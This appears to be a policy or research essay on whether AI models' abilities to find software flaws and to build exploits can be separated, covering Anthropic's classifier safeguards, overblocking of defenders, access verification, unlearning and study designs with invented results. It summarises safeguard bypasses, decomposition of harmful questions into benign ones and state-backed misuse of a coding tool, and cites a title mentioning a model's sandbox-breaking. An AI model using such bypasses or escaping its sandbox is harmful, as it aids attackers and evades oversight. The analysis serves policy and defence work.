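Finding and exploiting flaws are also best described as entangled, and leaving out cyber training has not separated them. Opus 4.8 found flaws at many OSS-Fuzz entry points and fully exploited none, but the next Opus model, Opus 5, trained under the same policy, built a working exploit in more than half of its Firefox attempts. Opus 4.8 would have stayed within a 10 per cent limit on the Firefox test, while Opus 5 would have far exceeded it. Another method, such as a removable module for exploitation alone, might still separate the two with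 acceptable trade-offs, but the module that Roland and colleagues tested covered attack and defence together.

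## What evidence would settle a separability claim that justifies a refusal?

Claude Opus 5 will search source code for flaws, but Anthropic's safeguards block requests to turn those flaws into exploits. Most of what could justify that refusal concerns the requests, the users and the other tools available, not the neural network. Showing that finding and exploiting flaws are separate capabilities, as Anthropic could argue, or a single capability, as a critic could argue, therefore wouldn't settle whether the refusal makes sense.

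### Three premises

A developer who answers benign requests and refuses harmful ones relies on three premises:

1. Recognition: she can tell harmful requests from benign ones.
2. Cost: refusing the harmful ones costs benign users little.
3. Containment: her answers to benign requests don't supply the harmful capability anyway.

All three conditions can hold even if the capabilities aren't separate in the weights. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. Fable 5.1 blocks risky security work for the general public, while Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. This arrangement would work equally well if finding and exploiting flaws were a single capability. Recognizing the requests depends on what they look like, the downside of refusing them depends on who sends them, and containment depends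 on what people can do with the answers.

Separation inside the weights wouldn't guarantee any of the premises either. Suppose a developer had a perfect off switch for exploitation, a narrower version of the modules that GRAM provides for whole fields. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to attack its own systems, may send the same request as a criminal, and the switch doesn't help the developer tell them apart. If the developer leaves the module off for everyone, the tester loses a tool he needs for his job. A criminal can still ask the model to find a flaw and then write the exploit himself, or get another company's model to write it.

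Separating the capabilities gives more durable protection than a refusal does. A refusal protects people only while the developer controls access to the model, because anyone who has the weights can run them without the developer's filters and train away the refusals. Separability therefore matters most for models that a developer releases for download or that someone might steal.

### Where the safeguards draw the line

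Anthropic screens requests in two stages. A probe reads the model's activations on all traffic and flags anything suspicious. A separate language model then examines the flagged exchanges, and the two verdicts together determine whether to block. In a post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic sorts security requests into four tiers:

| Tier | Examples | Treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
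| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, building exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block for general users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools already find | Allow many, block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, fixing known flaws | Allow, apart from mistakes |

The high-risk tier includes much of the daily work of security professionals. Anthropic says the legitimate cases differ from the harmful ones in context, meaning who is doing the work and with what authorisation. A filter that reads only the request can't check either. If 95 of every 100 people who send an identical request are defenders, even the best such filter must either block the 95 defenders or help the five attackers.

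Flaw-finding falls into two tiers, depending on what other models can do. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If someone had bypassed a model's safeguards and used it to find Log4Shell before then, the bypass would have been severe. The same bypass today would give an attacker nothing new, because every scanner detects the flaw. The model does the same thing in both cases, so the boundary between the tiers can move without any change in the model's capabilities.

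Anthropic used a simpler rule for Opus 5. According to *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the safeguards allow the model to look for flaws in source code but block searches of compiled programs, penetration testing and exploit generation. Attackers often lack the source code, so whether a request involves source code or a compiled program is a rough proxy for whether it comes from a defender or an attacker. Anthropic concedes that some people have innocent reasons to examine compiled programs. The proxy also fails for open-source software, because attackers can read the code as easily as defenders can. Anthropic had blocked more flaw-finding in Fable 5, but it applied the Opus 5 rule to Fable 5.1 in September 2026.

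### How much the filters block

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably benign. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin" and says the company made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Widening a filter's margin stops more harmful requests but also blocks more benign ones. In a hypothetical set of 100,000 security requests, 1,000 are harmful. A filter that catches 95 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 5 per cent of the benign ones stops 950 harmful and 4,950 benign requests. With a wider margin, the filter catches 99 per cent of the harmful requests and blocks 20 per cent of the benign ones, which stops 990 harmful and 19,800 benign requests. The wider margin therefore blocks 14,850 more benign requests to stop 40 more harmful ones, or about 370 for each. That might be justified if one successful attack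 could shut down a hospital, but not if the attacker could get the same help elsewhere.

There is fair evidence that the filters catch undisguised harmful requests. SC Media reports that when an outside tester tried 30 publicly known ways of evading safeguards on Fable 5, the model complied with none of the single-message requests for help with attacks. Another tester, Trajectory Labs, got past the same safeguards on Opus 4.8 to exploit one Firefox flaw, but needed five days of work.

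The published figures on how often safeguards intervene are harder to interpret. Anthropic said that Fable 5 would hand over to the weaker Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, counting biology and chemistry as well as security, according to the trade magazine CSO. It expected Opus 5's filters to intervene about 85 per cent less often than Fable 5's. Kelly quotes Anthropic as promising around 60 per cent fewer interventions per session for Fable 5.1 in its coding tool. In November, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 had blocked 55 per cent fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considered its safeguards as strong as before.

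All of these are relative figures or averages over many kinds of user. If security workers accounted for 4 per cent of sessions and the filters interrupted all of those sessions, the overall rate could still be below 5 per cent. To judge how much the filters hinder legitimate defensive work, we would need the interruption rate among defenders doing that work.

Defenders' complaints suggest their rate was much higher than average. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 had handed over his routine work on incident response and basic forensics during his first tests. Anthropic's scheme puts incident response in the benign tier. The French article *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité* reports similar complaints about simple code analysis, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*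 (2026) describes high refusal rates for defenders across the leading models.

But the security company Endor Labs gave 200 security-related coding tasks to Fable 5 and saw no refusals. Both reports could be accurate, since repairing code and investigating a break-in involve very different requests. CyberScoop's *Anthropic's new model is Mythos on a leash* quotes Anthropic's admission at launch that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal".

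Opus 5 provides some evidence that much of this overblocking was avoidable. Anthropic reports that Opus 5's filters catch nearly the same share of harmful requests as Fable 5's while blocking significantly less defensive coding. They also held up about equally well against an automated attacker with up to 400 calls to the model. These are the company's own tests, and they don't cover source-code searches, which Anthropic had decided to allow. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 per cent in August, but still barred virology and toxicology.

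How much a block harms the user also depends on what the user gets instead. If a weaker model answers, the user loses only the extra help the stronger model would have given. That loss matters little for a simple repair but a great deal to a defender who needs the best model available.

### What benign answers give away

Containment became an issue in June 2026, when Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify several flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. After learning of this, the US government restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone until the restrictions ended. Anthropic then tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same flaws, and that every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. So a perfect refusal by Fable 5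 would hardly have hindered an attacker in this case, though it might hinder one a lot if no other model could find the flaw.

An attacker can also break a plainly harmful question into ordinary ones that a safety system will answer, as Wybitul (2025) describes in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, therefore score a conversation as a whole. If a model gives three partial answers that add up to a working tool, it is counted as having supplied the tool.

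How much an answer helps can be measured by what the user would still have to supply. Someone who learns that an online shop accepts negative quantities has most of what he needs to cheat it, while someone who learns of a flaw in a browser still has to do most of the work of exploiting it. The claim that a model can help find a flaw without helping to exploit it is therefore plausible for browsers but weak for the shop, even though a filter might classify both requests as "finding a flaw". Anthropic acknowledges that defensive work can also help attackers, who can sometimes build an exploit from a public report of a flaw or from the patch that fixes it.

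### Refuse, verify, remove or monitor

The four main policies differ in what they assume about separability.

Refusing by category requires no assumptions about the network, but it does require harmful requests to be recognisable from their content, and legitimate users to be few or easy to serve another way. These conditions may hold for the example Siddiqui and colleagues give, detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal, which they would forbid in any context. They are much less likely to hold in security, where Oathout and colleagues say the people asking for help are overwhelmingly developers, students and defenders. Anthropic presents its block on high-risk work as temporary, until it has better ways to give access only to people it trusts.

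A developer who grants access by verified need distinguishes between users instead of between requests. Wybitul proposes refusing ambiguous requests by default and opening each category to users with suitable credentials, which range from an identity check costing less than $2 to a biosafety certificate. If the developer requires credentials only for requests she would otherwise refuse, nobody is worse off. Requiring them for material that is now freely available would make it harder for users to get. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 per cent of queries. The share would probably be higher for security, because much ordinary AI use involves code.

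This policy requires subjects to be separable, even if capabilities aren't. Wybitul acknowledges that some harmful knowledge may consist entirely of concepts that harmless work also requires, in which case every legitimate user would need verification. Linking identities to questions also creates a surveillance risk, and researchers in some countries can't get the relevant certificates. Anthropic already uses a version of this policy in its Cyber Verification Program, which loosens safeguards for approved organisations, and OpenAI does the same for defenders it has vetted.

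Anthropic also offers some users the results of a model's work without direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a product in which Mythos 5 scans a company's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The user cannot ask for an exploit. The interface separates finding flaws from exploiting them, and it would do so even if the two were the same capability inside the model.

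Removing the capability is the only one of these policies that requires separation inside the weights. The protection stays with the model wherever the weights go, but the penetration tester also loses the capability, whatever his credentials. Siddiqui and colleagues note that data filtering requires a developer to identify almost all the data behind a capability, while methods that change the weights can often work from an incomplete set. They don't think any single layer of protection is enough, and want to combine data filtering, changes to the weights and external filters.

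Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, proposes making security capabilities widely available and relying on monitoring, abuse detection and rapid response. He argues that defenders outnumber attackers and can check their own software before releasing it. He also argues that attackers will avoid monitored services and can use downloadable models that are only a few months behind. Stan (2026), in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*, reports that around 100 security leaders made a related argument in June, saying the government's restrictions on Fable 5 disarmed defenders.

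Saxe's case is stronger when the capabilities are less separable, because restricting attackers then means restricting defenders too. Data from Oathout and colleagues support his point about alternatives. They gave six models 1,849 misuse prompts, and the most compliant, a downloadable model, gave harmful answers to 44 per cent, while every closed model from a leading developer did so for less than 16 per cent. But they also describe a case that counts against his claim that attackers will avoid monitored services. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool against about thirty organisations. A provider that monitors use must also be able to recognise misuse, though it can draw on a user's whole history instead of one request, and monitoring helps only if the provider responds before the damage is done.

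### Why failures prove less than successes

A policy of removing one capability while keeping another depends on the claim that the two are separable, which a developer can establish with one working example. A critic who says that the capabilities are identical has to rule out every possible method of separating them, including those nobody has invented.

Failed attempts still count for something. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that two capabilities are separable or not, and that any given method has a 30 per cent chance of separating a separable pair. After three independent failures, the probability that they are separable is

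0.7³ ÷ (0.7³ + 1) = 0.26

and after ten failures it is about 3 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the independence is doubtful, since many unlearning methods are variations on gradient ascent. If all three methods always succeed or fail together, they amount to one attempt and the probability is still 41 per cent.

The 30 per cent matters as much as the number of attempts. Researchers can estimate it by trying the same methods on pairs of capabilities they know are separable, such as two subjects they trained into different modules. If the methods also fail on those pairs, their failure to separate finding from exploiting is almost no evidence that the two are inseparable.

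A success has to survive retraining, and even then it shows only that separation is possible in the model tested, not in its successor.

To establish identity, a critic needs a positive argument. One kind shows that a single function serves both purposes, as the toxicity predictor did in drug design. More generally, let b(x) be the model's answer to the benign task and a(x) its answer to the harmful one, and suppose that

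a(x) = g(b(x))

where g is a step that anyone can carry out cheaply. Any model that keeps b then supplies a as well. If there is also a cheap step back from a to b, neither can survive without the other, and for practical purposes they are one capability. Turning a list of molecules upside down is cheap in both directions. Getting from a browser flaw to a working exploit is expensive, so this argument doesn't show that finding and exploiting browser flaws are identical. A critic could use it for the shop.

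### A study that could decide it

Suppose a developer claims that she can remove a model's ability to build exploits and keep its ability to find flaws in source code. Before running any experiment, she should write down how she will measure each ability and how much loss she will accept, because she could choose limits afterwards to get almost any verdict she liked. She might measure exploitation as the share of supplied flaws that the model turns into working exploits on isolated practice systems, with all filters off, and flaw-finding as the share of previously unseen flaws it locates in whole projects. She might accept an exploitation score of at most 15 per cent and a loss of at most 4 points on any benign test.

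The benign tests should include patching new flaws, reproducing reported ones and diagnosing crashes, because these skills are closely related to exploitation. An average over many school subjects could hide a collapse in these skills, as with virology after RMU.

She also needs a reference model of the same size, trained without material on exploitation. Its exploitation score shows how much of the ability comes from ordinary programming and would therefore remain after any filtering of security texts. For the relearning test, she retrains every version on the same exploitation examples, tests them on unrelated flaws, and requires the treated model to score no more than 5 points above the reference.

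She should intervene in both directions. If she damages only exploitation, finding may survive because it is the easier task, so she should also remove finding and check whether the model can still exploit flaws that she supplies. She can check her methods on two control pairs, one known to be separable and the other a single task under two names, which no method ought to separate.

Here are invented results for a medium-sized model, in per cent:

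| Version | Exploitation | Finding | Patching | Exploitation after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 80 | 70 | 62 |
| Filtered reference | 12 | 78 | 68 | 20 |
| After unlearning exploitation | 10 | 79 | 69 | 57 |
| Exploitation module off | 14 | 77 | 67 | 22 |
| After removing finding | 55 | 30 | 62 | Not tested |

Unlearning gives the best results before retraining, but retraining restores 47 of the 50 points it removed, so most of the ability was still there. Turning the module off removes 46 points, and retraining restores 8 of them, about the same share as in the reference model. The module therefore meets every limit. The last row shows that a model that loses the ability to find flaws keeps most of its ability to exploit flaws someone else supplies, so finding and exploiting are not identical.

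She then repeats the experiment at other sizes. Suppose a much larger model scores 85 on exploitation, and its filtered reference still scores 38 because it is so good at ordinary programming. Switching off the module leaves the larger model at 40, far above the limit of 15. She can reach 15 by damaging the model further, but its score on finding then drops by 11 points. The method that separated the two abilities in the medium model has failed in the large one. Opus 5 built exploits without deliberate training on security, which suggests this worry is realistic.

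None of this shows what people could do with the model, so the study also needs user trials. Suppose the developer randomly assigns 1,000 volunteers to five equal groups and asks them to take control of an isolated practice system. These invented results are for the medium model:

| Help available | Volunteers who succeeded |
|---|---|
| No model | 6% |
| Model with exploitation module off | 10% |
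| Full model that refuses to build exploits | 12% |
| The same refusing model plus a free downloadable one | 30% |
| Full model without refusals | 48% |

Success rates with the refusing model and the model without the module differ by 2 points, which could easily be chance. As long as the developer controls access, separation in the weights would add little protection against these volunteers. Refusal seems to lower the success rate by 36 points, but by only 18 once people can also use the free model, assuming the free model doesn't help those who already have the full version. With 200 people in each group, the 18-point figure is uncertain by about 9 points either way.

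A parallel trial would measure how much each safeguard hinders defenders. Perhaps 80 per cent of them would finish a day's repairs with the full model, 77 per cent with the module off, and 68 per cent with the refusing model, whose filter keeps interrupting them because it wrongly flags repairs as attacks. Separation would then help with the premise about the burden on defenders, even though it did little for containment, because turning the module off avoids these interruptions.

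The laboratory results lead to one of four verdicts:

| Pattern of results | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Every intervention changes both abilities to match, the methods work on the separable control pair, and a positive argument shows one function serving both | Identical |
| Some intervention moves them apart, but every method that meets the limit on the harmful ability exceeds a limit on benign losses | Entangled, at those limits |
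| A method meets all the limits, and retraining restores no more than the reference model allows | Separable, by that method in that model |
| The abilities move together but nobody has a positive argument, or the methods fail on the control pairs, or the only apparent separation disappears after retraining | Undecided |

By these rules, finding and exploiting are separable in the invented medium model and entangled in the large one. Only a developer with a lot of computing power could train a filtered reference at the size of today's best models, so most such studies will probably use smaller models and extrapolate. That could mislead them, because in the invented example anyone who had tested only the medium model would have expected the module to work in the large one.
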